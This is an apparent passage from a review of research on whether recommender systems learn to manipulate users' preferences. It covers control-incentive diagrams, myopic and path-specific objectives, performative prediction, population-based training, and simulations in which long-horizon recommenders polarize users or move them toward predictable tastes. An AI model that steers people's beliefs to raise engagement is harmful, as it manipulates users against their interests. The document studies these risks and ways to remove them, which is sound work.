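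When γ = 0.3, the best policy is to show A, for an expected total of 0.39. If the system could show A and still get B's effect on tastes, the expected total would be 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. So the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's tastes, but it doesn't change them, because B, the only post that would, brings too little reward today. Using the same total, Krueger and colleagues would find no incentive to *show B*. "The system has an incentive to change its users" can therefore mean that the change itself would raise the expected total, or that the available way of causing it would.

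Everitt and colleagues also prove a test that uses only the diagram. A diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable, meaning that some choice of numbers would create one, if and only if a route of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to a score. Even when such a route exists, the real numbers may not create the incentive, and the diagram doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise treat an incentive on users' tastes as necessary but not sufficient for a system to learn tampering. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects the same kind of route to intention, since an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision affects that outcome and the outcome affects its score.

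The diagrams are therefore better at ruling out an incentive to change users than at establishing one. Even when they rule one out, the conclusion is only as reliable as the modeler's choice of which arrows to draw.

### Removing the incentive by training myopically

One way to remove a ranking system's incentive to change its users' tastes is to train it to ignore future rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses an influence diagram to prove that such myopic training leaves a system with no control incentive over any later state or reward.

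Myopic training doesn't remove incentives *within* a step. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender, the post changes the user's opinions before the user clicks, so a system that makes only one decision can still get clicks by changing those opinions. They suggest that a recommender might gain by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, since emotional users may be easier to predict. A ranker like X's, which gives a reply ten times the weight of a like, could favor a post that makes people angry enough to reply. That changes the user's mood but not necessarily their preferences, and myopic training doesn't reward the system for any anger that lasts until the next day.

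Myopia also has drawbacks. In the example, a myopic system loses 0.10 clicks per user over the two days, which a platform might accept. It can also pass over posts that are good for users. B could be a conspiracy theory, but it could also be the first lesson of a language course that few people click on and many come back to. A myopic system would pass over either one because it gets fewer immediate clicks.

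Myopia does not favor harmless posts either, as the earlier example of an irritating post showed. A myopic system would rank a clickbait post, C, with a 0.40 chance of a click today above A, even if C disappointed people so much that the chance of a click tomorrow fell to 0.10. Carroll and colleagues model clickbait in much the same way, and report that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

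Carroll and colleagues count the clickbait system as having an incentive to influence users, while Krueger and colleagues hold that myopic learners have no incentive to cause distributional shift. The disagreement is largely about definitions. Carroll and colleagues say that an incentive for influence exists if every optimal policy makes users develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. The clickbait system meets this condition, but it has no instrumental control incentive on tomorrow's tastes because it gains nothing from disappointing anyone. It would still show C if doing so had no effect on tomorrow's tastes. In the terms used here, showing C influences people but doesn't steer them. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is broader than the ones based on diagrams, and the broader one may well be more useful for judging harm.

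Farquhar and colleagues try to recover some of the lost foresight by adding a reviewer's judgment of how useful the action will be later to the immediate reward. If the reviewer thinks B is the start of a good course and adds 0.15 to its score, B wins by 0.35 to 0.30. The reviewer mustn't base this bonus on what users clicked afterwards, because that would bring the old incentive back. The system still has an incentive to please or mislead the reviewer. The tests of this method used language models and a simple grid world, not feeds, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for present-day systems. A platform would also need these judgments for an enormous number of posts, so in practice it would probably have to train another model to make them.

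### Removing only the route through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the system's long horizon and remove only its incentive to earn reward by changing users' tastes. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are a good candidate, since few people would trust a platform to specify which beliefs its users should have.

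A *path-specific objective* counts the effects of a decision on the score except those that pass through the delicate part. To compute it, the designers:

1. decide which variables are delicate;
2. choose a baseline, such as random recommendations;
3. estimate how the delicate variables would have developed under that baseline;
4. score every candidate decision as if they had developed that way.

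If the baseline leaves tomorrow's chance of a click at 0.30, A scores 0.30 + 0.30γ and B scores 0.20 + 0.30γ. A scores higher for every γ, as it did when the link was cut, but this time nobody has to prevent B from changing real users. The score can still include benefits that arrive by other routes, such as a post making people more likely to come back because they found the service useful.

A toy example shows how this differs from teaching a system to protect something. An agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path, which runs beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent takes the long path and gets 1 point, because pushing no longer improves its score. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the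 agent takes the short path. Similarly, a feed designed this way wouldn't work to create boxing fans but would show boxing to anyone who became one, which seems about right for boxing.

Designers who use this method need a correct causal diagram, and they need to observe users' tastes at least partly, although a platform mostly records clicks. Even large experiments generally can't identify the effects beyond a single step, because nobody can show a user B and also observe the tastes that the same user would have had after seeing A. Farquhar and colleagues therefore compute the objective in simulation, or use rougher substitutes such as holding tastes at their present values.

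Choosing the baseline is also difficult. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics on their own and gets poor recommendations from a system that relies on an outdated model of their tastes. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but those clicks already reflect earlier recommendations. A similar problem affects Everitt and colleagues' proposal to score a feed on a user model's predicted clicks, which Kenton and colleagues later disputed. Carroll and colleagues point out that taking people's development without the system as the baseline rules out helping them do better than that. This may be a reasonable sacrifice for a feed, but it would defeat the purpose of a tutoring program.

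### Why users still change

Suppose post B's chance of a click today is 0.35 instead of 0.20, and the rest of the example is unchanged. A myopic system and a system with the path-specific objective now both show B, because 0.35 is more than 0.30. The user's chance of a click tomorrow is then 0.50, the same as if the system had steered them. Both systems cause this change in the user, though neither is rewarded for it.

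Krueger and colleagues say explicitly that removing an incentive for a behavior doesn't prohibit it. They also distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them, and say the first is often better. A feed rewarded for keeping its users' preferences unchanged would have an incentive to hide good arguments from them.

Farquhar and colleagues measured the leftover influence in a simulated feed, borrowed from Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The simulation assumes that users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Path-specific training slowed the drift in their interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time, but it did not stop the drift. Even completely random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more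 because an accurate system keeps showing people the same topics.

So removing the incentive makes a feed safe only if users' tastes are what Farquhar and colleagues call *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people live with pressure from many directions and still think for themselves. But stability could fail, they say, if the posts a person finds most interesting, given their present views, are also the ones that would radicalize them. This is the kind of harm that reallyeli's by-product explanation describes, and neither myopic training nor a path-specific objective would prevent it.

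## Whether a system trained only to predict can learn to steer

Training rewards a ranking model only for predicting what users do, not for changing them. But its predictions determine what users see, which affects the clicks the platform uses to train the next version. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it forecasts. In one of their examples, a bank predicts that an applicant has a high risk of default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Similarly, when a feed predicts that a post will get clicks, it puts the post at the top, where more people click on it.

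### Stable and optimal predictions

Machine learning theory usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source. With performative predictions, the source depends on the model. Let D(θ) be the data that appear when a platform deploys a model with settings θ, and let ℓ be the error on one data point z. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

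A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of any model. A *performatively stable* model is one that no other model would beat on the data it produced. Retraining can settle on a stable model, because training again on the data that model produced returns the same model.

To see how far apart the two can be, suppose an outcome has mean 0 and variance 1 − p, where p is the prediction and must lie between 0 and 0.9, so a higher prediction makes the outcome less variable. The expected squared error is the variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean, or (1 − p) + p².

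| Prediction p | Variance of the outcome | Error from missing the mean | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.0625 | 0.8125 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Whatever p the platform deployed last, the outcomes average 0, so the best prediction for the data it collected is 0. Retraining therefore sets p to 0 in one step and keeps it there, with a loss of 1. The optimum is p = 0.5, with a loss of 0.75, but retraining would move the platform away from it even if it started there. On the data collected at p = 0.5, a prediction of 0 has a loss of only 0.5, which looks like an improvement on 0.75. Once the platform deploys that prediction, the variance goes back up and the loss rises to 1.

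Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, which is closer to a feed. Suppose users would click on one kind of post 60 percent of the time, and each point by which the model's prediction exceeds 50 percent adds a fifth of a point to the true rate. A second kind of post is the mirror image, starting at 40 percent. If the model predicts 60 percent for the first kind, the true rate becomes 62 percent. The retrained model then predicts 62 percent, and the rate rises to 62.4. Retraining settles at 62.5 percent, where the prediction matches the true rate. The model with the lowest squared error instead predicts 66.7 percent, when the true rate is 63.3. Overpredicting makes users' clicks more lopsided and so a little easier to predict, which gives a squared error of 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the model that retraining settles on.

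That optimum is a small example of Russell's mechanism, in which the system does better by making people more predictable. In their review *Performative Prediction* (2023), Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which fits the data, from *steering*, which changes people so that the data suit the firm better. How much a firm could gain from steering depends on how much it can change people. *Performative Power* (2022) shows that a firm with little power to do this can't do better than ordinary training on the data it observes, while a monopoly may have a lot of that power.

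### Where retraining leads

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is suitably curved and the data change only mildly in response to changes in the model. Without these conditions, the model can alternate between predictions forever. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half, and 1 otherwise. A platform that retrains only on its latest data will predict 0, then 1, then 0 again.

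*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes the condition on how people respond. Its theorem covers any "no-regret" algorithm, meaning one whose average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the platform picks at random among all the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it gets closer to stability the longer the algorithm runs. Retraining on all past data and gradient descent (the standard method of making small adjustments that reduce the error) both qualify if the loss has the right shape. The loss of a large neural network generally doesn't, so the theorem suggests how a real ranker might behave but doesn't guarantee it.

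Regret compares the deployed models with an alternative *on the same data*, and ignores the different data that the alternative would have produced. In the example with mean 0, a system that kept predicting the steering optimum of 0.5 would have a regret of 0.25 per round, because a prediction of 0 would have had a lower error on the outcomes that occurred. Every no-regret algorithm must therefore abandon the steering optimum and end up predicting close to 0 almost all the time.

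Retraining is therefore not a slow way of learning to steer, and it doesn't reliably produce good predictions either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods for finding stable models converge to the highest performative risk. A stable model may also have influenced people a great deal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. So an auditor who finds that a feed's predictions are accurate has learned very little about whether the feed changed anyone.

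What happens when the model's influence is strong? Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives a fairly reassuring answer. He assumes that the time people spend on a video depends partly on something the model can't affect, such as the video's quality, and partly on the model's own prediction, since the platform displays videos with high predictions more prominently. In the simplest case,

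next prediction = α × quality + β × last prediction

Suppose the prediction accounts for 90 percent of watch time and quality for 10 percent (α = 0.1, β = 0.9). A video that deserves 10 minutes starts with a prediction of 20. The next predictions are 19 and 18.1, and the prediction falls to about 13.5 after ten rounds and to within a tenth of a minute of 10 after 44. The initial overestimate fades even though watch time in every round mostly reflects the model's own prediction. When β is 1 or more, the predictions no longer settle on their own, but Hardt proves that a large enough penalty on big predictions, or rescaling them after each round, still recovers the ranking by quality.

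This depends on the influence being equally strong for every video. Hardt also works out the case in which its strength, β, varies, and there the prediction settles at s/(1 − β), where s is the part of the watch time that the model can't affect. Suppose one video has s = 1 minute and β = 0.9, and another has s = 3 minutes and β = 0.5. With retraining, the predictions settle at 10 minutes for the first and 6 for the second, so the first ranks higher, despite its smaller s, because its audience responds more to promotion. The model only predicted watch time correctly, given where the platform put each video, but from outside this would look a lot like a system that had learned which videos it could push.

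Hardt's result also requires every kind of video to keep appearing in the data, but a feed mostly records responses to what it has shown. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that retraining only on observed outcomes can distort the process and undermine the guarantee that it will settle at a stable model. This is a reason to expect odd behavior from feeds, but not steering in particular.

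### Copying the best performers

According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), finding the optimum is usually much harder than finding a stable model because it requires exploring how the data would respond to every possible model. A crude way to search is to deploy many models, each with its own users, and keep those with the lowest losses. In the example with mean 0, models that predict about 0.5 would have losses near 0.75, and models that predict 0 would have losses of 1. Selection would favor 0.5 even if no model had any information about why it did well.

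Population-based training works much like this. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune the settings that govern training, such as the size of each adjustment. Many models train in parallel by ordinary methods. Periodically, the method replaces weak models with copies of stronger ones and makes small random changes to the copied settings to continue the search. Jaderberg and colleagues compare this outer layer to a genetic algorithm. It can select for a different measure of success than the one ordinary training optimizes, which was part of its appeal.

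Krueger and colleagues tested whether adding this layer reveals incentives that ordinary training hides. They replaced the worst 20 percent of learners with copies of the best 20 percent. They used two "unit tests", environments so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive its training reveals.

In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the best immediate prediction for each is 0. But predicting above 0.5 for the second number removes all random variation from the first number at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, predicting 0 for both gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Always predicting just over 0.5 for the second reduces this to about 1.25 after the first step. A learner fails the test if it makes a worse prediction now to make later targets easier to predict.

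Learners almost never failed with plain gradient training, which adjusts each prediction according to the error on the current target. It treats that target as fixed, so it doesn't account for how today's prediction affects tomorrow's target. Learners often failed with population-based training. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had easier targets by the time the outer layer compared results, so the outer layer copied it.

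The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own past self, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Cooperation corresponds to the polarizing post in reallyeli's proposed test, because it gives up reward now for a larger reward later. A myopic learner should defect, so cooperating counts as failure here.

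Myopic learners trained by REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method, passed the test. When Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, many learners failed the test by cooperating, especially when populations were large and copying was frequent. Large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent copying gives its behavior more chances to spread.

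Copying after every round also produced cooperation, which is surprising because the outer layer was then comparing only immediate rewards. This probably happened because a learner's present behavior is correlated with its past behavior. A habitual defector usually plays in a situation made worse by its last defection and gets −0.5, while a habitual cooperator gets 0. Comparing one round's rewards therefore favors the cooperator, even though it would have earned 0.5 in that round by defecting.

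To check this, Krueger and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer layer that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over a set number of rounds. Cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one, so a longer horizon was enough to produce it. The second control had no outer layer and used Q-learning, which estimates the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. The learner gave no weight to future rewards and chose at random 10 percent of the time, yet it cooperated on 80–90 percent of rounds in three of five runs.

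Its estimates went wrong because it couldn't observe what it had done in the last round. Most of its defections followed other defections, which lowered the average reward for defecting, and most of its cooperation followed cooperation, so the two estimates ended up nearly equal. A feed that credited today's post with clicks due to yesterday's similar post could make the same error, although a ranker that takes the user's history as input has much of the information needed to avoid it.

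The Q-learning result is fragile because it depends on how the learner starts. In 30 runs, including the first five, ten learners mostly cooperated. All ten started with one invented memory of being punished for defecting and a first round that followed cooperation. Without a setup of this kind, the learner always came to defect. The result proves that setting the weight on future rewards to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but it's weak evidence that non-myopic behavior is common.

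Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to the next learner. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of plain training, though cooperation still reached as much as 20 percent with ten learners and copying after every round. Context swapping also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

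Whether a real feed learns to steer its users depends a lot on how engineers choose between models. If they compare models on the same log of past clicks, no model gains anything by changing users, because the log is already fixed. But when a company experiments on users, each model serves its own group for weeks and the engineers keep the one with the best figures at the end, so a model can win because of how it changed its group.

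### More drift in a toy news feed

Krueger and colleagues then built the toy news feed that Farquhar and colleagues later borrowed. At each step, a user of some type arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the user clicks on an article. Users of that type then become more interested in the type of article at the top and less in the others. Their loyalty to the service also changes depending on how much they liked that article, which affects how often they come back. The changes in interest and loyalty are both auto-induced distributional shifts.

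The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, with and without population-based training, and matched the random starting conditions. Population-based training compared the learners' accuracy every ten steps and copied the most accurate, but it had no measure of how users changed.

Population-based training raised accuracy faster. It also made users' interests shift sooner and further, and changed the mix of users more quickly. In most runs, one type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

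Because accurate recommendations cause more drift in this feed anyway, Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less drift than plain training below 60 percent accuracy and more drift above it. They concluded that only fairly strong learners could exploit the incentive that the outer layer had revealed.

That is plausible, but copying might also increase drift for a simpler reason. A learner trained on one audience and then copied to another will at first show the new users what the old ones liked, and users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. Copying learners at random rather than by accuracy would help separate the two explanations. If drift rose just as much, selection for accuracy wouldn't be the cause.

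Context swapping didn't work in the toy feed. It made no significant difference to the speed or extent of drift under population-based training, and without such training it mainly hindered learning. The copies of the environment in the unit tests always needed the same behavior, but the feed's audiences grew apart, so a learner that had adapted to one was poorly prepared for the next.

The main limitation is that Krueger and colleagues built the drift into this feed, as they acknowledge. Their experiment is evidence that changing the training method can increase existing drift. It doesn't show whether real users drift, or how fast. Even in the simulation, the pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests.

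### Drift without an incentive

A feed can also change users' interests a lot without any incentive to change them. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a simulated user whose interest in each item is a number. At 0 the user clicks half the time, at 1 about 73 percent, and at 2 about 88 percent. For a typical item that reinforces interest, the number rises slightly when the user clicks and falls by the same amount when the user doesn't.

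At 0 the two effects cancel on average. Above 0 the user clicks more often than not, so interest tends to rise, which makes the next click more likely. Below 0 interest tends to fall. With a step of 0.01, interest in an item that starts at 1 takes roughly 160 showings to reach 2. Jiang and colleagues call the process *degenerate* if the user's interests eventually move arbitrarily far from where they began. They prove this happens under mild conditions whenever the system keeps showing the same item.

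They compared five recommenders, each of which chose five items out of 100 at every step for 5,000 steps:

- *Random* picks items without regard to the user.
- *Oracle* knows the user's present interests exactly and shows the top five.
- *Optimal Oracle* shows the items whose appeal grows fastest with exposure, which maximizes long-term clicks.
- *UCB* and *Thompson sampling* learn from clicks and try out uncertain items, UCB more thoroughly.

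Interests drifted under all five recommenders. The drift was fastest by far under Optimal Oracle, followed by Oracle, Thompson sampling, UCB and, much more slowly, Random. Under every recommender except Random, the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to about five.

The most useful comparison here is between Oracle and Optimal Oracle. Oracle is a perfect myopic predictor. Given the user's current interests, it would choose the same items even if showing them had no effect on the user's later interests. Yet it quickly narrows those interests. Optimal Oracle picks items *because* of how they change the user, which is steering, and it causes much more drift.

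More exploration doesn't always reduce the drift. A little random noise in Oracle's choices sped it up by uncovering items that were more reinforcing than the original favorites, though larger amounts slowed it down again. A steady supply of new items worked better because it let a recommender avoid showing the same thing indefinitely. With enough new items, Random, UCB and Thompson sampling stopped the drift, but neither oracle did.

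A recommender can shift a user's opinion without responding to the user. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a person whose opinion at each step is a weighted average of their original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended content. Suppose the weights are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and opinions run from −1 (against some bill) to 1 (in favor). If a person who starts at −1 clicks every time on the same favorable article, their opinion settles at about −0.14. Because the article never changes, a billboard could have the same effect. In the model, people who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion, so users have some control over the outcome. A follow-up, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), adds friends to the model, so the feed can also influence a person indirectly, through friends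 who still click.

How much of this applies to real people depends on facts about them that a simulation has to assume. In *From "Filter Bubbles", "Echo Chambers", and "Rabbit Holes" to "Feedback Loops"*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) break the loop into three links: what users engage with affects what the feed shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. The algorithm determines only the first. When they reviewed the evidence in April 2023, they thought each link probably exists in some form, but that the effects may be small and vary with context. For recommender systems, the only model of the complete loop they cited was a simulation.

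Small changes in the assumptions about psychology can reverse the result. Jiang and colleagues show in a simpler version of their model that if a strong interest tends to fade with exposure instead of growing stronger, it settles at a fixed level regardless of how the system selects items.

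## Systems trained for long-term engagement, in simulation and in use

Optimal Oracle, the recommender that changed users fastest in Jiang and colleagues' comparison, is given each item's effect on the user's interests in advance. A real system would have to learn these effects from users' behavior. Two simulations have tested whether reinforcement learning can do this, and several platforms have tried reinforcement learning on real users.

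### Moving users to where they are predictable

In the 2022 paper that Russell cited to the Senate, Carroll and colleagues represent a user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. Engagement is 1 when an item points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 when it is at right angles to them, and −1 when it points the opposite way. At each step the recommender selects which kinds of item to show most, and the user chooses an item.

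The simulated users tend to adopt tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to look like the present one. So a recommender can shift their preferences toward a type of item by showing them a lot of it.

Carroll and colleagues also designed their users to choose more consistently when their preferences lie in some parts of the circle. Suppose a user picks between two equally common items, one a perfect match and the other at right angles. A user whose preferences point to 80° picks the match 73 percent of the time, and a user at 270° picks it 98 percent of the time, so expected engagement is 0.73 for the first and 0.98 for the second. This is a pure case of Russell's mechanism, because users have to pick something and so can't become predictable by ignoring everything.

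In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, all users started with preferences near 130°. Under random recommendations, their preferences mostly drifted toward the nearby region around 80°. The researchers then trained two recommenders by the same reinforcement learning method, one myopic (γ = 0) and one long-horizon (γ = 0.99). The long-horizon recommender moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in the region where users are most predictable. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but much less.

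The table gives total engagement per run, averaged over 1,000 runs. The first row shows ordinary engagement, with the chosen items scored by the preferences users had at the time. The next two rows show scores for the same items based on other preferences.

| Items judged by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
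| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the myopic one, but the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences.

Carroll and colleagues tried to prevent this by training the penalized recommenders to maximize the sum of all three measures, weighted equally. Moving users to a new taste then raises the sum only if the items also suit the tastes they would otherwise have had. The long-horizon recommender's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is less impressive than it looks because the training maximized this sum. Its engagement fell by 30 percent, a drop that Carroll and colleagues call slight but few companies would. The fall, from 7.49 to 5.28, left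 engagement below even that of the ordinary myopic system.

The penalty still worked when the designers had only the kind of data a platform has. Carroll and colleagues generated 10,000 ten-step histories under older recommenders, used them to train a model of how users respond and change, and then trained new recommenders on that model. When tested on the actual simulated users, the penalized recommender scored a sum of 15.52 and the unpenalized one 3.36. The model overestimated the sum for the unpenalized recommender that had trained directly on users, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but still ranked it well below the penalized one.

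The myopic and long-horizon recommenders differ only in whether training counts later engagement, so the extra movement is good evidence of steering inside this simulation. It is weak evidence about real feeds, because Carroll and colleagues built in the predictable regions and say they chose a setup in which a reinforcement learning system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences. They add that real settings need not have this property.

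### Polarizing first and collecting later

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a feed that recommends 30 political posts in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The system's input is how many posts from each source it has shown the user and how many of those the user clicked on. It has no access to the user's opinions, meaning their chances of clicking on posts from each source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click, and because the discount factor γ is 0.999, a click at the end counts almost as much as one at the start.

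The simulation has five users. The "strong left" user has a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other sources. The "moderate left" user's chances are 0.3 for left-wing posts, 0.25 for centrist ones and 0.1 for right-wing ones. Two right-wing users mirror these, and a centrist has a 0.4 chance for centrist posts and 0.2 for each of the others. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, their chance of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, until it reaches 0.75. Right-wing users' chance of clicking on right-wing posts changes in the same way when they see left-wing posts. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization, though they describe their version as greatly simplified.

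The system learned a three-phase strategy. With a left-wing user, roughly the first quarter of the posts it showed were left-wing or centrist, which reveals the user's political leaning. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. In the second half it mostly showed left-wing posts, which the user now liked much more. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and used the same strategy on four users who had not appeared in training.

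This is close to the test reallyeli proposed, because the system passes over a popular post for an unpopular one that changes the user. The centrist is a rough control, since nothing the system shows can polarize that user. The system recommended content the centrist already liked.

However, the user model more or less guarantees this result. Suppose the factor is always 1.2. Showing the strong-left user one right-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks at first but raises the chance of a click on each later left-wing post from 0.40 to 0.48, so the system recovers the loss within four posts. Four right-wing posts are enough to reach the cap. A system that starts with those four and then shows 26 left-wing posts can expect 19.9 clicks, compared with 12 if it shows only left-wing posts. Any method that reliably finds the best policy would find a similar one.

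Kasirzadeh and Evans deliberately used a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy, because a deep neural network might have settled on a safe policy even when a manipulative one would have earned more reward. That was reasonable for their question, but platforms use deep networks. The simulation also gave the system as much training as it needed, which avoids the problem of noise that Freitas-Groff raised.

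They also compared the learned policy with a crude one that recommends posts at random for the first ten, then sticks to whichever source has done best. The crude policy earned similar rewards, yet retraining the learning algorithm produced a polarizing policy every time. They take this as a sign that training favors the unsafe policy even when a safe one earns nearly as much reward. But about a third of the crude policy's random posts come from the opposing side, so it incidentally polarizes people too. It isn't clear how much reward a policy that avoided polarizing anyone would have earned.

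As a remedy, Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest combining several models and using long-horizon learning only for the interests of other parties, such as the people who make the posts. The part that represents the user's engagement would account only for the present.

### Long-horizon systems on real platforms

Flodorner's example of Facebook notifications is well documented. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a reinforcement learning platform that Facebook used to decide which push notifications to send. The previous system scored notifications much as a feed scores posts, with a weighted sum of predicted responses. The new one estimated the total future reward from sending a notification and from dropping it, and sent it if the reward from sending was sufficiently higher. The reward counted interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.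 The system's input was a set of features describing the person and the notification.

Facebook retrained this model every day on data from the people it was sending notifications to. The model at first performed as well as the old system, then better. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity but give no figure. An automatic controller kept the share of notifications sent close to the old level, so the gain probably didn't come from sending more of them. But Facebook changed the reward as well as the time horizon, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

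The platform also includes a check for engineers to run before they use reinforcement learning. It tests whether the system's actions affect some feature of the situation that also predicts reward. If there is no such feature, the engineers can estimate the return on each action separately and need nothing more elaborate. Facebook's check therefore requires the same path, from decision through the user's state to the score, that causal influence diagrams identify as a possible source of manipulation. The feature can be innocent, such as how many notifications someone has had today, so passing the check doesn't mean that anyone's opinions are involved.

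One of the two reinforcement learning methods YouTube has used is a recommender based on REINFORCE, which learned from logs of what an earlier system had shown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) illustrates the difficulty of learning from such logs with an example of ten items worth 1 to 10 points, where the worst item appears ten times as often as the best. A policy that learns from these logs without correction favors the middling items. Giving more weight to logged choices that the new policy would make more often than the old one solves the problem. YouTube tested such corrections on live traffic in stages, using each version as the control for the next. Those tests measured the effect of the corrections, not the effect of optimizing over a longer horizon.

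The other method, SlateQ, had a cleaner test. Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, ran it on YouTube's homepage for three weeks with a small share of users. The existing ranker predicted how much engagement a video would bring immediately. SlateQ instead predicted cumulative engagement, including later visits up to a fixed number of days, giving less weight to engagement further in the future. Both used the same data on each user's history, behavior, responses and fixed attributes. Users in the test group had sessions with significantly more engagement time.

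SlateQ makes the line between tool and agent look rather thin. Its network is still a predictor, with the same layers and inputs as the myopic one, and the platform still sorts videos by score. For each video a user clicks on, the training target is now

immediate engagement + predicted value of the next visit

where the myopic target had only the first term. The second term assumes that the recommender that produced the data will also choose the videos on the next visit. One round of training can therefore learn only what a single different video leads to under the old policy. But Ie and colleagues point out that repeating the cycle of training and serving improves the policy step by step, and so a retraining loop of this kind could build up longer plans.

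Long-horizon training isn't necessarily worse for users than myopic training. In one of Ie and colleagues' simulations, the myopic system improved the average quality of recommended items by about 15 percent over random recommendations. The long-horizon version they later tested on YouTube improved it by about 30 percent and also got more engagement. But Carroll and colleagues' long-horizon recommender served its simulated users worse than the myopic one by two of their three measures. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the researchers designed the simulated users.

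### Rewarding people for coming back, and other recent systems

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, rewards its system for getting people to return. Ordinary ranking models can't optimize for this, according to Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, because a return visit follows many videos and there is no obvious way to divide the credit among them. Their reinforcement learning system significantly raised retention in live tests, and Kuaishou launched it fully in its app. A later Kuaishou system, described in *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), estimates the long-run value of a user's relationship with a particular author. *RecoMind* (2025) optimizes over a single session on a video platform and compares its policy directly with one that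 optimizes only one step ahead.

Some companies pursue retention without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) describes a Pinterest ranker that predicts whether a user will revisit a Pin after saving it. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) avoids methods like REINFORCE because they are often hard to train and deploy. *Action-Aware Generative Sequence Modeling for Short Video Recommendation* (2026) reports higher retention from a model of what users do during a video and when they do it.

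| System | What raises its score | How far ahead it looks | Live-test result |
|---|---|---|---|
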